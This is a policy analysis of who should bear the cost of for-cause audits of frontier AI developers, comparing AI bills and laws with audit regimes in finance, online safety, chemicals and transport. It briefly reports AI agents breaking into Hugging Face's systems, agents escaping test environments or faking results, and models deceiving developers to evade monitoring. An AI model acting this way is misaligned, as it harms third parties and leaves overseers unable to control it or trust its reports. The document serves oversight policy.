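# Who should pay for for-cause audits of AI developers

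## What a for-cause audit is and what it costs

In an audit, outsiders check a company's records, systems or conduct against a standard. A routine audit happens on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An authority orders a for-cause audit in response to a specific sign of misconduct or serious failure, such as an accident, a complaint or a whistleblower's report. The FDA, which regulates food and medicines in the US, carries out both kinds. It uses surveillance inspections to monitor factories and the quality of their products. It carries out for-cause inspections when it has reason to believe that a plant has quality problems, or when it wants to follow up complaints or check that a firm has corrected an earlier violation.

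The practice is new in AI. Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information check these companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would combine periodic assessments, continuous automated monitoring, and reviews after major events, including new releases and serious incidents. Only the incidents would call for a for-cause audit, since releasing a new model is not grounds for suspicion.

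Embedded assessment also begins without any suspicion. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. For example, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company hardware, office space and internal tools.

Hardly anyone has written about who should pay for a for-cause audit of an AI developer. Most of the evidence comes from finance, food safety, tax, environmental law and arms control, where governments have had to decide who pays.

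### The parties

The auditor examines the developer, and may be a government inspector, a nonprofit, a commercial firm or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or certifies to assess AI developers. A regulator or court usually orders the audit, and so decides whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify one.

Somebody also has to raise the suspicion that leads to a for-cause audit. Relias Media's *No need to panic when OHRP comes a calling* cites a federal compliance official who says that complaints about US research on human subjects come from the subjects, whistleblowers, investigators, research coordinators, advocacy groups and the press. In the European Union, an official panel of independent experts can also raise suspicion by issuing a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, which lets the European Commission use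 its investigative powers, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

One party can fill two of these roles. The FDA both orders its inspections and carries them out with its own inspectors. A developer that reports its own failure raises the suspicion that leads to its audit, and it may hesitate to report if it would have to pay for that audit.

### From the trigger to the bill

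The closest example of a for-cause audit in AI is an inquiry at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how they worked.

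This inquiry was voluntary. OpenAI asked for it after the incident, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The incident did not even oblige OpenAI to file a report under California's frontier AI statute, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. The inquiry still went through most of the stages of an ordered audit, so it is a fair guide to where the effort goes.

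A for-cause audit starts with a trigger, the event or evidence that allows an authority to order one. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, staff traced the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day, and the company publicly claimed responsibility on July 21. A statute would have to define how serious an incident must be to count as a trigger, because there are many possible triggers. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and it wants deep investigations only of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

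The authority then issues an order naming the company, the legal ground and, ideally, the payer. In OpenAI's case, an agreement of July 29 took the place of an order. Unlike a routine audit, a for-cause audit comes without advance notice. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, for example, publishes the phases of its routine audits in advance, so health insurers can prepare their data and staff (*Routine Program Audit Process Overview*, 2025). A for-cause order is likely to arrive just when the people who understand the problem are busy fixing it. OpenAI's own investigation was still running while the outside team was asking its researchers for data.

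The scope sets out which questions the auditors may answer. The scope at OpenAI had seven, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and in what order events had happened, and it covered June 26 to July 13, a window OpenAI had defined. METR had already published close equivalents of six of the questions, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. None was about whether OpenAI had broken a law or one of its own safety commitments, so a rule that makes payment depend on the result could not have been applied. A regulator that wanted such a rule would need to include a question about compliance in the scope from the start.

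Access determines which documents, records of model behaviour and models the auditors can examine, and which staff they can speak to. It also shapes the work that follows. For example, the investigators visited OpenAI three times, although they and OpenAI had planned only the first, a two-day visit.

| Days on site | Agent transcripts to hand | Computing limit, tokens per minute | Draft sent to OpenAI |
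|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | about 80, then about 285 | 40 million | August 1 |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 180 million | August 7 |
| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 400 million | August 19 |

(A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one.)

The inquiry grew because the investigators kept finding that their data were incomplete. After the second visit, they estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to study a nearly complete set. The planned two days on site became six, so a fixed fee agreed in July would have been badly wrong.

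For assigning costs, an audit can end in one of three findings. The auditors may show that the developer complied (cleared), show that it committed a violation (breach found), or be unable to show either (inconclusive).

The auditors then write a report. The developer checks the draft for factual errors and asks the auditors to remove trade secrets, which may take several rounds. OpenAI returned comments four times between August 2 and August 24. The investigators published their 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account.

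The investigators charged no fee, in line with METR's standing policy, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth.

### Where the money goes

An audit of this kind has five sorts of cost, and they behave very differently.

The most familiar cost is the auditors' time. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that reviewers' fees typically rise with the hours they spend, and that reviews take longer when a company's relevant information is scattered across many teams. Wijk and colleagues put no price on their own labour, but their timeline gives a rough ceiling. Four weeks passed between the agreement and publication, so if all three investigators had worked on nothing else, at an assumed rate of $20,000 a week each, their labour would have cost $240,000.

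A more careful audit would probably cost more than that. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and they sometimes took a while to catch the agents' errors. TNW quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge calling the human time spent on such work "completely inadequate".

The next costs are computing and access to models, which in AI can exceed the cost of labour. The $400,000 works out at about $300 per transcript, though some of it was spent on other data. TNW treated the sum as the first concrete figure for the cost of verification, and pointed out that the law has not settled who should pay for the computing.

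The sum overstates what OpenAI gave up. A developer's list price has to cover chips and electricity, and also contribute to research, salaries and profit. When it gives credits away, it bears only the cost of running the model, unless its machines are full and the auditors displace paying customers. If running the model cost half the list price (an invented figure, for illustration), OpenAI spent $200,000. Similarly, when attackers stole a METR access key and used credits worth about $600,000, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* described that sum as commercial value rather than a direct financial loss, since the developer had supplied the credits free.

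If a public agency had bought the same computing at list price, it would have paid the full $400,000, and the company under investigation would have profited from its own audit. An order could avoid this by requiring the developer to supply the computing at or below cost.

How much computing the auditors need also depends on how much access the developer gives them. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small detection programs to do three audit tasks with varying access, data and computing. One task was to detect when a language model was lying. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal workings, the detectors scored 0.90 on average, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92. Another task was to detect whether a developer had swapped in a model's answer to a different question. Programs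 given only the final answers did no better than chance, however much data and computing they had. These were controlled experiments, most of them on small models, so the exact trade-offs between access, data and computing will not carry over to a real audit. But they suggest that restricting access can raise the auditors' costs, and that past some point spending more cannot make up for the restriction.

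The third cost is the time of the developer's own staff and lawyers. Homewood and colleagues list management time spent negotiating terms, interviews with employees, and legal teams that supervise which documents go out. Some of this work is the same however narrow the review, so the burden is heavier for small companies. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and other staff spent time assembling datasets, checking the investigators' calculations and redacting drafts. OpenAI was also paying for its own investigation. The company says in its technical report on the incident that it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

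An audit can delay a release if the company or the authority holds the model back until the auditors finish. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of policies for a company found not to comply, from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until it complies in every area. Some delays that coincide with an audit have another cause. OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible for the break-in and cut off its own researchers' access to it, but it did so in response to the incident and would presumably have done so even without METR's involvement.

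Disclosure can harm the company if auditors leak or mishandle what they learn, or if published findings damage its reputation or help its competitors. In November 2026, Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors when it limited what METR could publish about the pace of Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Disclosure may also harm the public if the secrets concern security or dangerous capabilities.

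### Who pays first and who pays in the end

A cost rule can shift only what one party can invoice to another, which is little more than the auditors' time and computing. A legislature could order the government to refund the legal fees of a developer that the auditors cleared, but to refund staff time it would have to rely on the company's own records. A late release or a lost secret produces no invoice, and only the developer claiming the loss could estimate it. The developer bears these losses even when someone else pays the auditors in full, and for a large company they may well be the larger part of the cost. Delaying a release by a few weeks could plausibly cost more than everything the investigators used at OpenAI, although Wijk and colleagues give a figure only for the credits.

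The part of the cost that can be shifted has a first payer, who pays the auditor while the work is going on, and a final bearer, who is left with the cost after any refund or recovery. A regulator can pay the auditors each month and recover the money from the developer if they find a breach, or the developer can pay at the start and claim a refund if the auditors clear it. The first payer can also be a pooled fund, which a third party collects from many developers and pays out to auditors. Paying in advance strains a small developer more than a large one, while recovering the money later brings in little if the developer has gone bankrupt in the meantime. At OpenAI there were no refunds, so OpenAI bore the cost of the computing, and METR, which is funded by donations, bore its share of the labour.

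Four rules cover most of the ways to decide who ultimately pays for an audit. The developer pays under a company-pays rule, and the government or another outside funder pays under a public-pays rule, in both cases regardless of what the auditors find. Under a finding-based rule, the developer pays only if the auditors find a breach. Under a pay-unless-cleared rule, the developer pays unless the auditors show that it complied.

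The finding-based and pay-unless-cleared rules differ only when the audit is inconclusive. In a case the size of the OpenAI inquiry, with labour priced as above and computing at list price, the difference would be about $640,000. Inconclusive results could be common. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they give, and at the highest grade auditors can rule out material deception by the company. They judge that neither this grade nor the one below it is feasible yet. Auditors who cannot rule out deception will find it hard to say that a developer complied, so under a pay-unless-cleared rule the developer would pay for the audit even if it had done nothing wrong.

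## What AI laws and agreements now say about payment

Legislators in the US and the EU have written careful rules on how an AI developer may pay its routine auditors, but almost nothing on who pays for a for-cause audit. Readers mostly have to infer that from other clauses, such as those on whether an official can order an audit and who then hires the auditor.

The most important texts are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill before Congress; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); New York's RAISE Act; two California laws on auditors and official recommendations for extending them; and the EU's AI Act.

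| Text | Can an official order an audit for cause? | Who hires the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No | Developer | Developer, whatever the result |
| FRONTIER Act, ad hoc assessment | Yes | Developer, or the official picks an IVO | No rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Developer | Developer, whatever the result |
| New York RAISE Act | No, and it has no routine audits | Nobody | Developers fund the regulator |
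| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, audits are voluntary | Developer | Presumably the developer |
| California recommendations | The state would investigate after a shutdown | Perhaps the state, for routine work | Developers pay fees for routine work |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | European Commission | No clause charges the developer |

### The FRONTIER Act

This bill comes closest to creating for-cause audits of AI developers in the US. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs.

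The bill covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their duties would depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
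| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit, ongoing assessment by an IVO, and ad hoc assessments |

A company must meet both thresholds to enter a tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but taken in only $3 billion would count as large, and nobody could order an ad hoc assessment of it. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

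Section 4(c) would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own frontier AI framework, the published document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer would choose the auditor, provided that neither had a financial interest in the other, and could pay for the work. It could not make the payment or its size depend on the auditor's findings, since an auditor who earned more for a clean report would have a reason to write one.

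This ban governs only what the developer pays the auditor, so it allows some arrangements in which the developer's cost depends on the result. Suppose a regulator hires an auditor for $500,000 (an invented figure), pays in full whatever the result, and then recovers the money from the developer unless the auditor clears the developer. Only the developer's share depends on the result. The ban would, however, stop a developer from hiring the auditor itself on the understanding that it owes nothing if cleared. So Congress could combine a finding-based or pay-unless-cleared rule with section 4(c), as long as someone first pays the auditor unconditionally.

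Section 5 would also require each very large developer to retain a licensed IVO, which would assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The section does not mention fees, so the ban on result-based payment in section 4(c) does not clearly extend to IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure rules for IVOs, and could presumably include a similar ban.

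Section 5(h) allows the Under Secretary, at any time, to require a very large developer to obtain an "ad hoc assessment" or a licensed IVO to submit a report. The Under Secretary may do this to check an earlier assessment, to see whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, including after a critical safety incident. This is broader than a for-cause power, because a substantial change to a model would be enough even without any sign of wrongdoing.

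The bill counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would plausibly have qualified.

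The FRONTIER Act has no rule on who would pay for an ad hoc assessment. The payer would depend on who received the Under Secretary's order. A developer that received one would have to engage an IVO and would presumably pay it like any other contractor. This amounts to a company-pays rule, because even a developer that was cleared would have no right to a refund.

It is less clear who would pay for an order to an IVO. If the developer already retained that IVO, their contract might cover the extra work. But the Under Secretary could choose any licensed IVO, and would have good reason to choose a different one to check the first one's findings. The new IVO would be entitled to see the developer's records and interview its staff, but would have no contract under which to bill for the work. If it refused the order, it could lose its licence, since the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of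 an IVO that fails to meet its obligations under section 5.

The bill does not set aside public money for this either. Section 4(k) lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The Under Secretary could also make other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the IVO system, and might use that power to decide who pays for ad hoc assessments. A developer could object that Congress wrote one fee into the bill and would have written in another if it had wanted one. A sentence in section 5(h) saying who pays would avoid the dispute.

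If Congress wanted the result to determine who pays, it would also have to decide which result counts. IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about that, and falling short is not in itself a violation that carries a fine. IVOs would also determine whether the developer had followed its own framework. That finding would be a better basis for payment, because it is much closer to a yes-or-no question and a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law.

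A very large developer that ignored an order under section 5(h) would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Refusing for one day could therefore cost more than an assessment the size of the OpenAI inquiry. The same maximum applies to breaches of section 4, including failing to have the yearly audit. A large developer that fails to register, or to pay its registration fee on time, could owe $10,000 a day.

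The highest penalties apply to emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating one could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The government would do the investigating, and before a final order the Secretary would have to put the factual basis in writing, with a technical assessment if the department had published relevant methods. If the developer asked for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it, whereas a pay-unless-cleared rule would put the burden of proof on the developer.

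### Illinois and New York

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the audits start on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

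Such a developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the Illinois act's section on frontier AI frameworks. The payment clause matches the federal bill's almost word for word. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the result.

The act does not let any state official order a for-cause audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who review the reports and may pass them to other authorities. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report of a routine audit, whereas the federal bill would let the Under Secretary see an IVO's full report on request. If the attorney general suspected wrongdoing, the state would presumably have to use its general powers of investigation and pay its own investigators.

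Illinois also defines an incident more narrowly than the federal bill does. Loss of control or unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. If legislators later added a for-cause audit triggered by this definition, audits would rarely begin before someone had been hurt.

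Illinois does make developers pay for the regulator. Each large developer owes a share of what the agency expects to spend administering the act that year, plus a share of any earlier deficit, and the fees are normally non-refundable. The act does not say how to calculate the shares. In a hypothetical case where administration costs $2 million and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000. Even if most of the money went on examining an incident at one developer, the other four would pay 80% of the total.

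This resembles a pooled fund, except that the money goes to the regulator rather than to auditors. If the legislature let the agency commission for-cause audits, it could probably pay for them from these fees. The whole industry would then bear the cost, whatever the auditors found.

The Illinois act's penalties would not help pay for audits, because only the attorney general can sue for them and the proceeds go into one of the attorney general's own funds. A developer that fails to have its yearly audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Unlike the federal bill, the act does not count each day of delay as a new violation. The narrow inquiry at OpenAI cost about $640,000 in labour and computing, so a full audit of a large developer might well cost more than $1 million. In that case, the developer could save money by skipping its first audit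 and paying the fine.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also makes large developers pay assessments that support its administration, but it does not require independent audits of their compliance, according to the law firm Cooley. The state would therefore conduct any investigation under the act itself, and developers might cover some of the cost through the assessments. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, according to DLA Piper.

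### California

California regulates who may audit an AI system but does not require anyone to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state to sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a further, voluntary credential as an independent verification organization (IVO).

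No official can order an audit under these laws, so a developer that wants one hires the auditor and presumably pays. The laws do bar an auditor from taking a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and they require an IVO to report each year on any funding sources that bear on its independence.

A developer that pays for an audit may get some legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to pay for routine audits while things are going well, but less reason to pay after an incident, when they may expect a bad report. Cooley warns that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, so a developer might be paying for evidence against itself. A voluntary system is therefore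 least likely to produce an audit when a for-cause audit would be most useful.

Within days, Newsom moved to go further with Executive Order N-9-26, of September 18, which set deadlines of May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 1, 2027 for key work on the register of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also told state agencies to consult experts and advise by November 16 on whether large developers should have IVOs on site to conduct periodic audits. Such a requirement would make embedded assessment, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily, a legal duty.

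The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends compulsory assessment of AI developers. Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Verification would cover training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

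Two of the panel's recommendations concern money. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel said the state should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. The panel was concerned about auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The other recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. Both recommendations assume that developers will keep paying for audits, even if the state chooses the auditors.

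The surcharge would make audits more expensive without paying auditors more. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a developer would pay $1.1 million for a $1 million audit. That matters little if the audit is compulsory, but it would discourage a company from commissioning an extra one after an incident. The surcharge would also raise nothing when auditors work for free, as METR did at OpenAI.

The part of the recommendations closest to a for-cause audit is the investigation that would follow a shutdown. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. After each order, the California Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, UA.News reports. Because a state office would do this work, the state would pay for it first. Neither UA.News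 nor CalMatters mentions any plan to recover the cost from the developer. None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Its members return to Sacramento on December 7.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out a state law making developers pay for for-cause audits. The bill does not settle who pays, so if it passed in its present form, the Under Secretary would have to decide by regulation or leave the question to contracts between developers and IVOs.

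### Outside the United States

Most of the foreign audit rules that Cooley compares with the Illinois act do not depend on suspicion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

The EU's AI Act provides for something close to a for-cause audit. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a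 fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not require the developer to pay for the experts' work. The Commission appoints the experts, so it would pay them initially. It would also bear the final cost unless the implementing rules on the use of experts provide otherwise.

EU product law has a finding-based rule under which the public authority pays first. Under Regulation 2019/1020, which also applies to AI systems, national authorities check products already on sale. Article 15 lets member states authorise these authorities to reclaim from a company all the costs of their activities in cases of non-compliance, including testing.

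Member states can choose whether to use Article 15, and it fits finished AI products better than the general-purpose models underneath them, which the Commission supervises. If a company sells a hiring tool built on another developer's model and the tool breaks the rules, a national authority could make the company repay the cost of testing the tool. But the model's developer would owe nothing under Article 92 for an evaluation of the model, even if the evaluation found a breach.

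## Rules under which the result does not matter: the company always pays, or the public does

The European Commission pays the experts it sends to examine a model under Article 92, regardless of what they find. In Illinois, a developer pays for its yearly audit, also regardless of the result. Regulators in finance, online safety, chemicals and transport have applied one of these rules to companies that gave them cause for concern, and some publish what the work costs.

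### Reviews of UK financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms in the UK. If it has concerns about a firm's activities, it can order a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays in every case, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

The power comes from section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which applies whenever a regulator has required, or could require, information from the firm. According to the Act's official notes, the regulator must also reasonably need the report for its work. Neither condition requires wrongdoing, and the FCA can order a review just because it wants more analysis. Section 166 is therefore broader than a for-cause power, and a firm could pay for a review when nobody suspects it of anything.

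The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways of appointing the reviewer. Usually the firm proposes someone, the FCA approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract and pays. The FCA can also sign the contract itself, using a standing panel of suppliers and sometimes a tender, and then require the firm to cover the cost. In that case the FCA would presumably pay first, but the firm still ends up paying.

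In the year to March 2026, the FCA ordered 31 reviews, and the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of them. Twelve reviews dealt with financial crime, eight with controls and risk management, and only one with technology. The FCA ordered another eight between April and June 2026, and the firm signed the contract in all of them.

The 19 reviews that finished in the year to March 2026 cost £47.6 million in total, or £2.5 million on average. The three insurance reviews cost much less. A review of one intermediary cost £257,940, and reviews of two insurers cost £366,844 together, according to the FCA's freedom of information response, *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 reviews cost about £47 million, or £2.9 million on average.

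Even a regulator with years of experience cannot give a firm a rough estimate of what a review will cost without knowing the review's scope. At about $640,000 in labour and computing, the OpenAI inquiry would have been one of the cheaper reviews, though its scope was narrow.

### Reviews of online services

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a similar power under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, and it is closer to a true for-cause power. Ofcom can use it to identify or assess a failure, or possible failure, to comply with duties such as assessing the risk of illegal content or protecting children. Ofcom can also use the power to understand the risk of a failure, but only if it considers that the provider may be at risk of one.

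Ofcom can appoint the skilled person itself or make the provider appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. Either way, the provider owes the fees and expenses directly to the skilled person, so Ofcom never has to advance or recover the money. If the provider does not pay, the skilled person can ask a court to make the debt enforceable like a court order. The Act makes no exception for a provider that the review clears.

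Subsection (8) creates this debt in a single sentence. A similar sentence in the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO bill a developer with which it had no contract.

Section 104 also puts costs on people who are not under suspicion. The provider's current and former staff, and other internet companies, must give all the help that the skilled person reasonably requires. Under the Act, the provider must pay the skilled person's expenses, but section 104 does not require it to pay the expenses of those who help. In AI, a similar duty might fall on a cloud company that hosted the model, or on a victim such as Hugging Face.

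Ofcom has to get a skilled person's report in one situation, before it orders a service to deal with terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The provider pays for that report too, although the report is meant to help Ofcom decide what to require.

### Audits after chemical accidents

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to check their compliance with accident-prevention rules every three years, and has generally let them use their own staff. In 2024 the EPA decided that after a reportable accident, the plant must hire an outside auditor for its next check. State and federal officials could also demand an outside audit if conditions at a plant might lead to an accident.

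The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the 2024 rule estimated the cost of these audits by type of plant.

| Type of plant | Estimated cost per audit |
|---|---|
| Simple processes, fewer than 20 staff | $44,758 |
| Simple processes, 100 staff or more | $52,640 |
| Complex processes, fewer than 20 staff | $107,694 |
| Complex processes, 100 staff or more | $118,246 |
| Large government facility | $121,480 |

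The EPA expected about 94 audits a year, costing $7.5 million in total, or about $80,000 each. It left out the cost of any repairs the auditors might recommend, because it had no data on them. The estimated cost per audit is far below the FCA's average, probably because a chemical auditor checks one plant against fairly detailed rules, whereas a skilled person may have to work out how a whole bank has handled suspicious payments. A for-cause audit of an AI developer also seems likely to cost more than a chemical audit, because hardly any detailed technical standards exist for AI.

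In the same analysis, the average accident between 2016 and 2020 caused $5.5 million of damage, but the median was about $50,000. A plant that had a typical accident would therefore pay more for its audit than the accident had cost, at least in the kinds of damage that the EPA could price. The audits make financial sense only because a few accidents are disasters. They would cover their cost if they prevented about 1.4% of the $540 million of damage that accidents cause each year, leaving aside the cost of repairs.

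AI incidents may well have a similar distribution, with many small failures and an occasional very bad one. If so, a low trigger threshold would send most audit bills to developers whose incidents did little harm. Legislators could justify that if small incidents predict large ones, but the chemical data support this only in part. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 279 (more than a third) had another within ten years and 522 did not.

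The EPA cited these figures in February 2026, when it proposed to withdraw or narrow the rule, which had been due to take effect on May 10, 2027. One option would scrap the outside audits. The other would require them only from plants with two accidents in five years, start them three years after the final rule, and end the requirement after ten years. Both options would remove the officials' power to demand an audit because of dangerous conditions. The comment period closed on April 10, and the EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule.

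The EPA's reasons are mostly about evidence. It says it has little data showing that outside audits improve compliance, and none showing that enough qualified auditors exist. It also worries that a poor audit could divert a plant's money and staff from real hazards. It still sees a clear benefit from the outside audits it negotiates in enforcement settlements, where it already has a case against the company, and will continue to use them.

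The history of the rule also shows a weakness in making companies pay. The EPA created the audits in 2017, rescinded them in 2019, restored them in 2024 and may now rescind them again. Because companies pay the whole cost, the government can count abolition as a saving for industry, in this case about $7.5 million a year. A government that wanted to help AI developers could present ending for-cause audits the same way.

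### Investigations at public expense

Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The NTSB does not bill the airline or aircraft manufacturer for an investigation, whether the cause turns out to be a faulty part, a pilot's mistake or the weather.

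Companies still contribute to publicly funded investigations. The NTSB can make an airline, manufacturer or trade union a "party" to an investigation, and the party then lends technical staff and shares what it knows at its own expense. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. In a similar arrangement for AI, a public investigator would pay its own staff and the developer would supply engineers, logs and computing. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, except that METR's donors paid instead of taxpayers.

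The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not decide who is legally liable. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. These limits encourage companies to be frank, but they also mean that a rule basing payment on the findings would have no finding of liability to use. The scope of the OpenAI inquiry created the same problem.

The FDA's for-cause inspections are different because the inspectors do look for violations, but the FDA does not bill the factory for an ordinary for-cause inspection, whatever they find. The company pays to fix any problems and may lose sales in the meantime. Drug companies also provide some of the FDA's money through fees they pay when they apply for approval and each year afterwards, but these fees do not depend on whether the FDA suspects the company of anything.

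Both agencies rely mainly on salaried staff, so one more investigation costs them relatively little until their staff are fully occupied. An agency that hires outside experts for its cases needs additional money for each one. If the FCA had paid for the reviews that finished in the year to March 2026, it would have needed £47.6 million.

### An accident investigator for AI

Two 2026 proposals would bring parts of this model to AI. METR calls for independent investigations of the worst incidents, and the Californian panel proposes a state investigation after every shutdown order. The state would presumably pay for its own investigations. METR relies on donors, who may be willing to fund an occasional inquiry, but a legislature could hardly make audits compulsory and then depend on donations to fund them.

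In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine US audit regimes, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the approval of medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and compliance was expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, public bodies were heavily involved in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For some telecoms equipment, private auditors collected and judged the evidence under the public body's supervision.

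Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models themselves, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave most checks of governance and security to private auditors under public supervision. They recommended paying both kinds of auditor from a mix of public budget and industry fees.

Their evidence is more relevant to who should do the work than to who should pay. They did not measure how effective each of the nine regimes was, and none of them was for investigating accidents. The proposed mix of funding is best read as a reasonable judgment about AI audits in general.

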